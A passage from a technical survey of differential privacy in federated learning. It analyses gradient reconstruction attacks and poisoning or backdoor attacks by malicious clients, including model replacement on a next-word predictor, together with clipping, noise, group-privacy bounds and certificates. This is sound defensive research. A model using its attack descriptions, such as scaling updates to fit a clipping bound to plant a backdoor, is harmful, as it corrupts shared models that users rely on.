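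The linear layer gives the same ratio. Each of its outputs provides a noisy copy of the input, and an attacker who knows all the $s_i$ can combine the copies to reduce the error in each pixel to $\sigma/\|s\|$. Clipping limits the length of the layer's gradient, $\|s\|\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}$, to at most 1. For a picture whose pixel values are around 0.5, $\|x\|$ is about 28, so $\|s\|$ is at most about 1/28. With $\sigma = 1$, the error in each pixel is at least about 28, or 55 times the pixel's value.

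An attacker with prior knowledge has fewer directions to search. If the attacker has a program that draws realistic faces from 100 adjustable settings, the relevant noise has a length of only about 10. If the attacker has two candidate pictures and wants to know which one the client used, only the noise along one direction matters, and its standard deviation is 1, about the same size as the signal. If the two candidate updates have length 1 and are at right angles, they are 1.4 apart, and the attacker picks the correct one 76% of the time.

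### Formal limits on reconstruction

DP limits what any attack can achieve, even if the attacker knows the model, the noise distribution and every training example except one. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of guessing that example without seeing the output. After seeing the output of an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private method, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

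To see why, suppose the method had run without the missing example. Its output would contain no information about that example, so the attacker would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Including the example can raise the probability of the outputs that lead to a correct guess by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$.

A large $\varepsilon$ can therefore prevent reconstruction without preventing membership inference. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 3,000. If the missing example is one of a billion equally likely possibilities, the attacker's chance is at most 0.0003% plus $\delta$. If the attacker knows everything about a message except a four-digit code, the limit is 30%. Membership inference has only two possible answers, and an attacker who starts with even odds could be right up to 99.97% of the time.

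For Gaussian noise, the same comparison gives a tighter limit. If a client sends updates of full length in $T$ rounds and the attacker sees each one with noise,

$$P(\text{success}) \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \sqrt{T}/z\big)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $a$. With $z = 1$, this gives:

| What the attacker has to determine | 1 round ($\varepsilon \approx 5$) | 4 rounds ($\varepsilon \approx 12$) | 16 rounds ($\varepsilon \approx 27$) |
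|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the client sent a known update or nothing | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Which of 2 candidates is correct | 84% | 98% | 99.997% |
| Which of 10,000 | 0.3% | 4% | 61% |
| Which of 1 million | 0.009% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Which of 1 billion | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 2% |

The first row gives the best possible accuracy starting from even odds, and the other rows give upper limits when all candidates are equally likely. The $\varepsilon$ values are for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. After four rounds, an attacker can identify a participant fairly reliably but has almost no chance of picking the right data from a million possibilities.

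These limits depend on what counts as a successful reconstruction. An attacker is very unlikely to guess an exact face by chance, but hair colour has only a few common values. A large $\varepsilon$ that protects the face may therefore give no protection for hair colour.

Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, took a different approach and bounded the average error of a reconstruction. Their attacker knows the model, the noise distribution and the distribution that the data comes from, but not the client's other examples. For an input with $m$ values, any estimate $\hat x$ satisfies

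$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x - x\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{tr}\, J_F(x)] + m\lambda}$$

under technical conditions on the data distribution and the estimate. The Fisher information $J_F$ measures how strongly the noisy gradient depends on the input. With independent Gaussian noise on every weight, its trace is $\|\partial g/\partial x\|^2/\sigma^2$, the summed squares of the rates at which each gradient entry changes with each pixel, divided by the noise variance. The term $\lambda$ measures how much the attacker knows in advance. It is near 0 if all inputs are about equally likely, and large if the data varies little. Chen and colleagues describe it in their proof as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the inequality they use holds only for the largest.

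If $\lambda = 0$, doubling the noise quadruples the bound. For the linear layer with known $s_i$, the formula gives an error of $\sigma/\|s\|$ per pixel, exactly what the attacker achieves by combining all the outputs. Chen and colleagues say their bound is not tight for deep networks, so the best attack may be much less accurate than the bound allows. They use the bound mainly to decide which weights should get more noise.

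The bound is an average, so some pictures may leak far more than others. It also guarantees little against attackers with strong prior knowledge, because a large $\lambda$ makes the bound small however much noise the client adds. Squared error is itself an imperfect measure of privacy, since a picture with shifted colours can have a large error and still be recognisable.

### Measured protection and its cost in accuracy

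Zhu and colleagues measured how much noise it took to stop their attack and how that noise affected accuracy on CIFAR-100. Dimitrov and colleagues did the same on FEMNIST, with 50 images per client, 10 passes and known label counts. Neither group clipped the updates in these tests.

| Test | Gaussian noise | Result of the attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Pictures recovered | 76.3% |
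| | Variance 0.001 | Recognisable, with flaws | 73.3% |
| | Variance 0.01 | Attack failed | 45.3% |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | None | 65.5% of pictures recovered | 70.1% |
| | Standard deviation 0.01 | 48.0% recovered | 68.9% |
| | Standard deviation 0.03 | 17.2% recovered | 66.1% |

A variance of 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the noise levels overlap. In both tests, noise of that size lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points, and some pictures could still be reconstructed. Zhu and colleagues stopped their attack completely only with noise that lowered accuracy by 31 points.

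Dimitrov and colleagues also tried setting half of the gradient's entries to zero at random. This left 27.6% of the pictures recoverable, with a model accuracy of 66.6%, a slightly worse trade-off than the stronger Gaussian noise gave.

This noise is far too weak for a useful DP guarantee. If the clients had also clipped their updates to length 1, a standard deviation of 0.03 would give $z = 0.03$ and an $\varepsilon$ of about 700 for a single round. Yet the noise cut the number of recovered pictures by almost three quarters. An attacker who starts from random pixels has thousands of values to determine, and even a little noise in each direction adds up. However, only experiments support relying on such weak noise, and they can test only the attacks that exist.

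### Attacks that withstand more noise

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, replaced the search with a trained model. Their attacker takes pictures similar to the client's, computes their gradients at the current weights, adds the same kind of noise as the client, and trains a network to predict each picture from its noisy gradient. The network learns which features of a gradient survive the noise and what pictures usually look like.

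When noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the gradients of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack had a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.150 for direction matching and 0.124 for a search guided by a picture generator. Both older attacks did worse than a plain grey picture, which would score roughly 0.06 because CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The trained attack's typical pixel error was about 11% of the brightness range. It still outperformed the older attacks with just 500 auxiliary pictures. When its auxiliary pictures came only from classes that the client didn't have, plus synthetic pictures based on them, its error was 0.029.

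Wu and colleagues also tried to recover text from gradients. They froze the layer that turns words into numbers, because its gradient directly reveals which words the text contains. They measured success by the share of tokens (words or parts of words) recovered in the correct position.

| Model under attack | Noise | Older search attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classifying sentences | None | 8% | 62% |
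| | 0.001 | 5% | 54% |
| Small next-word predictor | None | 74% | 90% |
| | 0.01 | 64% | 82% |

The attack on the next-word predictor worked even when it was trained on random words instead of real sentences. The words were drawn according to how common they are, and the attack recovered 90% of the tokens despite the noise. The predictor's labels are the words of the text itself, and labels are the easiest part of an example to recover. The tests used one short text at a time and noise well below the 0.1 used in the picture test. The models were also small, with about 86 million trainable weights in BERT and about 1.1 million in the next-word predictor.

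Li and colleagues gave the attacker a generative model, a network trained on public pictures to produce new ones from a short list of numbers. The attacker searches over that list instead of over pixels, so every candidate is a plausible picture. On faces with noise of 0.1, the best older attack reached a PSNR of 3.1, and this one reached 11.1. The recovered faces matched the originals in features such as hair, skin colour and pose, but showed different people.

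Some of that match may come from the generator rather than the gradient. The PSNR of Li and colleagues' attack stayed between 10.1 and 11.2 against four quite different defences, and under clipping alone it was lower than the PSNR of plain direction matching. A useful baseline would be how closely a random face from the same generator matches the target. The generator also limits what the attacker can recover. In one test, the recovered picture showed a dog of the right breed but left out the person in the original photograph.

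Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Diffusion*, tried to remove the noise before reconstructing the data. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data, on gradients from unrelated pictures, then applied it to client gradients with noise set for $\varepsilon = 2$. On CIFAR-100, this raised the cosine similarity to the clean gradients from 0.98 to 0.99. But the initial similarity of 0.98 means the noise was only about a fifth as long as the gradient, whereas in the running example it is 1,000 times as long.

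An $\varepsilon$ of 2 allowed so little noise because Liu and colleagues divided the sensitivity by the size of the client's dataset. That much noise protects one record within an average over all of them but barely changes the average. At $\varepsilon = 1$, denoising raised the PSNR on handwritten digits to 17.9, from 14.7 for the best older attack, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where the two attacks scored 18.25 and 18.24.

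The limits set by differential privacy hold for any calculation on the output, including a denoising network, so none of these attacks breaks them. The attacks succeed against noise levels that researchers had chosen because earlier attacks failed against them. Li and colleagues, for example, also recovered a picture after both clipping and noise, but their noise level of 0.1 and clipping bound of 4 meant that $z$ was at most 0.025.

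### How serious the practical risk is

Wang, Hugh and Li (2023), in *More than Enough is Too Much*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat of recovering training data from gradients. Real clients take many local steps, often with momentum and changing learning rates, so the server can't calculate a gradient accurately from their update. One client's data also tends to contain many examples with the same few labels, which makes the labels harder to estimate.

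They also found that the published code for several attacks set the initial weights to random values between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, a much wider range than the default in PyTorch, the software the attacks use. Larger weights make the gradients more revealing. With default weights, Zhu and colleagues' method recovered much noisier pictures, and with a trained model the pictures were hardly recognisable. Even under conditions chosen to favour the attacker, direction matching recovered only one picture from a batch of 16.

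Heavy noise isn't worth the lost accuracy if the threat is small. Wang and colleagues found that Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, reduced accuracy to 91.5% of its undefended level on handwritten characters and 83.1% on CIFAR-10. They propose adding noise selectively, mostly in the first local steps.

Their experiments covered the attacks of Zhu and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues, but stronger attacks exist. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered nearly half of a client's 50 pictures after 100 local steps without knowing the labels. This result addresses the objection about local steps but not the one about training, because the networks were small and untrained. The attacker also knew the training settings, which *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* treats as a strong assumption in its own tests of federated averaging. The assumption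 is realistic if the server chooses those settings and sends them to the clients.

The risk therefore varies widely between systems. It is lowest when clients with large datasets fine-tune a well-trained model and the server sees only the sum of many updates. It is highest when clients have little data, train from scratch or work with short texts, particularly if the server has similar data of its own. A curious server can store every update and attack the most revealing one later, so an average success rate over all rounds understates the risk to a client that takes part in many.

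## Why clipping and noise limit a malicious client

Clipping limits how far one client can move the shared model in a round, and noise makes the effect of a small move uncertain. Both protections are most reliable when the server does the clipping and adds the noise, as in DP-FedAvg.

### Clipping caps the push

Without clipping, a client that sends a large enough update can move the average anywhere and so replace the whole model. In the running example with 1,000 clients, an update of length about 1,000 moves the model a distance of 1. A server that clips at $C = 1$ shrinks this update to length 1, so the attacker moves the average by at most $C/n = 0.001$ per round. One attacker then needs at least 1,000 rounds to move the model the same distance, and ten attackers need at least 100, even if no other client's update counteracts theirs. Xie and colleagues found that multiplying malicious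 updates by 50 or 100 made little difference once the server clipped them.

Clipping limits the length of each client's update but not its direction. Honest clients have different data, so their updates partly cancel, while attackers can all push the same way. If the honest updates together move the model by 0.05 in a round, ten attackers can add 0.01, a fifth as much, although they make up only 1% of the clients. In a direction that doesn't affect the honest clients' losses, honest updates may not counteract the attackers' updates.

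Clipping alone does not limit how much an attacker can change the finished model; that limit also requires noise. After one malicious update, the honest clients compute their next updates at slightly different weights, and the gap between training with and without that update can grow.

### Noise blurs what is left

Central noise has a standard deviation of $zC/n$ along any direction of the average, so one attacker can shift the average by at most $1/z$ standard deviations, which is one standard deviation in the running example. The noise doesn't cancel this shift, so the model still moves by 0.001 on average. But if a shift of 0.001 were enough to plant a backdoor, the noise alone would often plant or remove one.

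Attackers can persist, however. If $k$ of them push in one direction for $T$ rounds, their pushes add up in proportion to $T$, while independent noise grows only with the square root of $T$:

$$\frac{\text{push}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{k\,T\,C/n}{\sqrt{T}\,z\,C/n} = \frac{k\sqrt{T}}{z}$$

In the running example, this gives:

| Attackers | Rounds | Total push | Noise in that direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
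| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Adding attackers strengthens an attack more than adding rounds, because ten attackers stand out from the noise as much in one round as a single attacker does after 100. Weak DP masks an attack much less. With $z = 0.15$, one attacker's contribution in one round is already almost seven times the noise, so most of the protection has to come from clipping.

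This calculation makes two simplifying assumptions that favour the attackers. It assumes that one direction stays useful throughout training, although the direction that best plants a backdoor changes with the weights. It also assumes that honest clients never correct the damage, although they will tend to do so if the backdoor raises their losses.

The assumption that attackers join every round matters most when the clients are phones. Suppose the server draws each of a million clients with probability 1/1,000 in each of 1,000 rounds. An attacker then takes part about once and pushes the model by 0.001, while the noise in that direction builds up to a standard deviation of 0.032. It would take about 32 attackers to match that. But if 1% of the clients are malicious, their pushes add up to about 10, more than 300 times the standard deviation of the noise.

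### Why changing direction doesn't help

Instead of pushing steadily in one direction, a cleverer attacker could, for example, study the model after each round and choose the next update accordingly. The ratio $k\sqrt{T}/z$ limits this attacker too. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines a form of privacy with a single parameter $\mu$. A method satisfies it if telling from the output whether a person took part is at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. This definition generalises the comparison of a push with noise.

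One round of clipping and Gaussian noise has $\mu = 1/z$. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) explains that the parameters of several rounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so $T$ rounds give $\mu = \sqrt{T}/z$. The parameter also grows in proportion to the number of clients, a property that *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) also uses, so $k$ clients give $\mu = k\sqrt{T}/z$.

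If some outcome has probability $p$ without the attackers, its probability with them is therefore at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + k\sqrt{T}/z\big)$$

This is the same formula that limits reconstruction, with $p$ replacing the attacker's chance of guessing an example in advance. Suppose a model would label green cars as birds with probability 1% if every client were honest. With $z = 1$, one attacker in one round can raise this to at most 9%. The limit rises to 37% for one attacker over four rounds or two attackers in one round, and to 95% for one attacker over 16 rounds.

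These figures compare training with the attackers to training without them. If each attacker instead replaces an honest client, it can change the sum by up to $2C$, because the honest client's update might have pointed in the opposite direction, and the ratio doubles.

### Group privacy

The general argument does not depend on the kind of noise, because the definition of differential privacy covers malicious clients. DP-FedAvg's guarantee relies only on the length of a clipped update, so it holds whether the client trained normally, swapped its labels or wrote the update by hand.

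To extend the limit to $k$ clients, change them one at a time. Let $P_0$ be the probability of a bad model when all clients are honest, and $P_j$ the probability after $j$ of them have turned malicious. Each change affects one client, so

$$P_1 \le e^{\varepsilon}P_0 + \delta, \qquad P_2 \le e^{\varepsilon}P_1 + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}P_0 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

and after $k$ steps

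$$P_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

This property is called group privacy. With a negligible $\delta$ and $P_0 = 1\%$, the limits are:

| Total $\varepsilon$ | 1 malicious client | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | No limit |
| 3 | 20% | No limit | No limit |

Here $\varepsilon$ covers the whole training run. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts with $\varepsilon = 4.6$, which would allow a single client to raise a 1% risk to 99%. One user among 763,430 could hardly do that in practice, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

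The $\delta$ term can also matter. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and ten attackers, $\delta$ is multiplied by 227. The result is negligible if $\delta$ is $10^{-9}$, but Xie and colleagues used $\delta = 0.0029$ in image experiments with 200 users, which would make the $\delta$ term alone 66%.

The limits also depend on which change the stated $\varepsilon$ covers. If it covers adding or removing a client, turning an honest client malicious counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the limits hold for half as many attackers.

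### A floor under the attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to bound how close an attacker can get to its goal. The attacker poisons up to $k$ examples in a centrally held training set. It knows all the data, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers drawn. A function $c(\theta) \ge 0$ measures how far a trained model $\theta$ is from what the attacker wants, for example by its squared distance from a target model. The attacker tries to minimise $J$, the average of $c(\theta)$ over the noise.

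If training on clean data $D$ gives an average cost $J(D)$, and the method satisfies DP with $\delta = 0$, then any poisoned dataset $D'$ satisfies

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities. For one poisoned example,

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty P_D(c > a)\,da \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^\infty P_{D'}(c > a)\,da = e^{\varepsilon}J(D')$$

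because DP limits the change in each of these probabilities to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Repeating the step $k$ times gives the bound. To divide the cost by $\tau$, the attacker must therefore poison at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least seven examples and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the minimum numbers are one and five.

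The version for $\delta > 0$ is weaker because it requires the cost to have an upper limit and does not rule out an attacker reducing the cost to zero with a finite number of examples.

Actual attacks fell far short of what the bound allows. Ma and colleagues tested an attack on a private logistic regression with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trained on 317 artificial examples. The loss that the attacker was minimising was 3.43 with ten poisoned examples and 1.20 with all 317 poisoned, whereas the bound would have allowed it to fall by a factor of trillions. They suggest that the bound is loose because it ignores how the learner works, or that stronger attacks may exist. Part of the remaining loss comes from the learner's own noise, which scatters the model around the point the attacker steers it towards.

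### Two certificates for federated learning

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a result. Xie and colleagues derived two certificates for federated learning with user-level DP, where the limit is the number of malicious clients. Both hold whatever updates the attackers send, as long as the server clips every update and adds the noise correctly.

**Certified prediction.** The first certificate guarantees that the predicted class for a given input stays the same. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top class, taken over the randomness of training, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ attackers can lower the first to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A$ and raise the second to no more than $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. The top class stays on top as long as the lower limit exceeds the upper one, which means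 that $k$ must be below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

With a larger $\delta$, the fraction becomes $\big(F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta\big)/\big(F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta\big)$.

If the top class has a confidence of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, then $K = 2.89$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the certificate covers two malicious clients. Two attackers can lower the top confidence to no less than 0.33 and raise the runner-up's to no more than 0.14. With three attackers, these limits are 0.20 and 0.22, so the certificate no longer rules out a change of class. At $\varepsilon = 3$, $K$ is 0.48, and the certificate doesn't cover a single attacker.

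Lowering $\varepsilon$ helps only while the model remains confident, because the extra noise also makes its predictions less certain:

| $\varepsilon$ | Top confidence | Runner-up | $K$ | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 14.5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 |

Xie and colleagues found that an intermediate $\varepsilon$ worked best. When 200 users trained a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the certificates covered at most about four attackers, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, and the model was still 97% accurate on clean data. For the harder task of telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15. Both tasks have only two classes. When the users' data differed more, the models were less confident, so the certificates covered fewer attackers.

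This certificate applies to an average over many training runs, whereas an operator normally trains one model. Xie and colleagues estimated the average from 1,000 models. Each run uses the private data again, so by their accounting the total privacy loss is the number of models times $\varepsilon$. For the digits, the total is about 630, far too high for a useful guarantee if the models are released. Training fewer models reduces the privacy loss but makes the estimate less certain. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covered up to four attackers with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15, but only at a confidence level of 80%.

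**Certified attack inefficacy.** The second certificate extends Ma and colleagues' bound from poisoned examples to malicious clients. For a backdoor, $J$ is the model's average loss on pictures with the attacker's mark and chosen label, so a high $J$ means the backdoor doesn't work. With $k$ attackers and a negligible $\delta$, $J$ can't fall below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)$. Measured losses were close to this lower bound when there were few attackers or the attack was strong, but the gap widened as the number of attackers grew.

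In the tests of Xie and colleagues, stronger privacy always improved this second certificate, but not always the first. The formulas suggest this is because a certified prediction needs a model that is confidently right, while an attack can fail even on a mediocre model. For a fixed $J(D)$, a smaller $\varepsilon$ always raises the floor. But $J(D)$ also depends on the noise, so the improvement may not hold when the noise is extreme. For example, a two-class model that noise has reduced to guessing gives the attacker's label half the time without any attack.

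Both certificates also work with record-level DP, where $k$ counts poisoned examples. When clients add the noise themselves, the record-level certificates assume that even malicious clients run the prescribed training code and corrupt only their data. They also cover much less. At $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$ on the digits, user-level DP covered about five malicious users and all their data, while record-level DP covered about 12 poisoned examples.

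Neither certificate covers the case in which honest clients add local noise and attackers don't, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

### Robust statistics and privacy

Statisticians studied resistance to bad data long before federated learning. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and changing the 5 to 5,000 raises the mean to 1,002 but leaves the median at 3. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, argued that robust estimators such as the median are a good starting point for private estimators, because if one record barely affects an estimate, a little noise can hide that effect.

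Robustness is not enough for privacy, though, because a robust estimator only has to be stable on data from a well-behaved distribution, while a private one has to be stable on every possible dataset. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 jumps from 0 to 1 if a single zero changes to 1. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that a private estimator must be insensitive to ordinary records as well as outliers. Dwork and Lei's solution, called propose-test-release, is to propose a limit on how much one record can change the estimate, test privately whether the dataset is safely within that limit, and release a noisy estimate only if it passes.

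Proving that privacy implies robustness is easier than proving the converse. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) gives a short proof based on group privacy. If an $\varepsilon$-differentially private estimator (with $\delta = 0$) is badly wrong with probability at most $\beta$ on clean data, then after $k$ records are corrupted it is badly wrong with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$. It therefore tolerates about $1/\varepsilon$ corrupted records with little loss of reliability.

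Robust estimators are usually meant to meet a stronger standard, which is to tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, show that private methods can meet this standard if their failure probability $\beta$ is extremely small. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1% of 10,000 records corrupted ($k = 100$), $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is $e^{50}$, so $\beta$ must be well below $10^{-22}$. Their result also requires $\delta$ to be zero or exponentially small, which is stricter than usual practice.

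*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and independent work by Asi and colleagues give a general method for turning robust estimators into private ones. The method scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change before the robust estimator gave roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the score rises. Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, which makes the choice private. The choice is also accurate, because an answer far from the truth would require many changed records.

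Asi and colleagues proved that, for estimates of one or a few numbers, the best possible private and robust errors are essentially the same at matching levels of $\varepsilon$ and corruption. The link is looser in high dimensions, and Hopkins and colleagues call the broader relationship "more subtle". In one of their examples, where many means are estimated at once to within a fixed error in each, the standard analysis of the conversion requires far more data than necessary.

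These theorems concern means, covariances and regressions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the conversion to properties of the dataset itself, rather than the distribution behind it, but still works with means and linear regression. The conversion is generally slow because it has to score every possible answer. Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including the mean and covariance of normally distributed data.

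Neural networks have too many weights for the general conversion. The theorem of Asi and colleagues requires an estimator that tolerates a corrupted share of at least roughly $d/(n\varepsilon)$. With a million weights ($d$), 1,000 clients ($n$) and $\varepsilon$ near 1, that share would be about 1,000, but a share can't exceed 1. The theorems also define success as getting close to one true answer, whereas a network has no single correct set of weights, and a backdoored network can be accurate on almost every ordinary input.

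## What experiments show about clipping and noise against poisoning

At privacy levels that leave a model useful, the certificates cover at most a few malicious clients, but researchers have tested clipping and noise against much larger attacks. Tight clipping alone stopped some early backdoors with almost no loss of accuracy, but attackers have since beaten it by sending updates as long as the clipping bound allows.

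### Early federated tests

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model replacement, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model and scales up its update so that it survives averaging. In the paper's tests, a factor of 100 replaced the whole shared model, and one attacker in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The attack made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds and a next-word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

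Clipping by the server undoes the attackers' multiplication of their updates, so the researchers also tested the attack against user-level DP, in one round of next-word training with 1,000 clients. The attackers knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled their updates to fit. The attack still worked for some sentences when attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in the round. A bound of 15 prevented it from working for five of the ten sentences tested. With that bound and noise of 0.1 on each weight, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped it but also greatly reduced the predictor's accuracy.

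The result fits a comparison of the attackers' push with the noise. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise on a plain average of 1,000 updates, then $z = 0.1/(15/1{,}000) \approx 6.7$. That is a lot of noise for private training, but 50 attackers who push in the same direction still move the average by $50/6.7 \approx 7.5$ standard deviations.

Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients a round. Their attacker tried to make the model classify 7s by particular writers as 1s. The attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all users being malicious, and knew the bound. With a bound of 3, it searched for the best backdoored model within a distance of 0.1 of the current weights, then multiplied the change by 30.

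Clipping to a bound of 3 stopped this attack, while bounds of 10 and 5 did not. Naseri and colleagues report that the bound of 3 cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 5%. It had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy because 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. At a bound of 5, which was too loose on its own, adding weak DP noise reduced the success rate further and barely hurt accuracy.

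The test made the attacker's task harder because honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the targeted writers, and updates from those clients then worked against the backdoor. In the image tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature. Sun and colleagues also note that a stronger attack may exist within the bound, since an attacker could design the worst permitted update directly or plan over several rounds.

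### Poisoned examples in centralised training

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) varied clipping and noise separately. They used DP-SGD on centrally held data, so the attacker could only add training examples.

They first measured how poisoned gradients differ from clean ones, using small pictures of clothes. When they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress", the poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed partly in the opposite direction. The difference in length was greater when they re-trained a finished model, whose gradients on clean data were already short. When they instead added a white square to some pictures and labelled those pictures "coat", the poisoned gradients were long at first but shrank as the model learned to recognise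 the square.

Clipping should therefore work well against a single poisoned example, and it did in one test. The attacker knew the model and wanted it to misclassify one target. The attacker altered an example from another class until the model's internal representation of it nearly matched the target's, but left its label unchanged. Re-training on this example could then make the model assign the target to the example's class. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping at 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than 10% of its original accuracy.

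The loss of accuracy varied with the task. On the clothing pictures, clipping at 1.0 reduced the attack's success rate to 1.3% and lowered accuracy by 4% of its original value. On CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 reduced the success rate only from 50% to 21%, and the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave the same success rate, but the model lost 15% of its accuracy, so adding noise doesn't always make the trade-off worse.

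Several poisoned examples can overcome clipping because their shortened gradients add up. On Purchase-100, attackers who could add more examples succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping bound. Lowering the bound from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of examples they needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding noise stopped most or all of these attacks but made the model much less accurate. With a bound of 4 and $z = 0.4$, the success rate fell to 7.1% and a successful attack took 27.5 examples on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. For a larger network, $z = 1$ cut the success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by 61%.

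Hong and colleagues blame this loss of accuracy on DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise throughout training, even though the gradients shrink as the model improves. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass over the data, but this scaling would remove the privacy guarantee.

DP-SGD also helped when the learner used it for only part of the training. Re-training an ordinary model using DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 4 and $z = 0.01$ reduced the success rate of single-example attacks from 46.6% to 17.8%, and of multi-example attacks from 100% to 61.6%. Using the same settings for the original training but not for the re-training reduced the success rate of single-example attacks to 16.7%. Multi-example attacks still always succeeded, but they needed 3.5 examples on average instead of 1.8.

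The results for untargeted attacks depended on how the attacker chose the examples. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell coats from dresses and added 40 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones. Randomly swapped labels reduced its accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping at 4 limited the drop to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit. A stronger attack, which optimised the poisoned pictures, reduced accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping at 2 increased the drop to 21.7%, and noise had almost no effect.

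The 4,320 pictures in the stronger attack were 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 copies of two dresses. Their gradients all pointed in a few fixed directions, so together they dominated the total even after each one was clipped. Hong and colleagues call these pictures unrealistic, and anyone who looked through the data would notice the copies. This objection is weaker in federated learning, where the server can't look through its clients' data.

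### Central noise, local noise and weak DP compared

Naseri and colleagues compared the defences on handwritten digits, using a set-up similar to Sun and colleagues'. The 2,400 clients had 100 pictures each. Training ran for 300 rounds, and each round used 30 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its pictures white and labelled them all as 0. Without a defence, the model classified 88% of pictures with the white pixel as 0 and was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures.

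At $\varepsilon = 3$, local noise reduced the attack's success rate to 10% and central noise reduced it to 6%. With a clipping bound of 5, the rate was 37% for clipping alone and 16% for weak DP. When Naseri and colleagues lowered the bound to 3 without adding noise, the rate was 7%. Tight clipping alone therefore did about as well against this attack as local or central noise.

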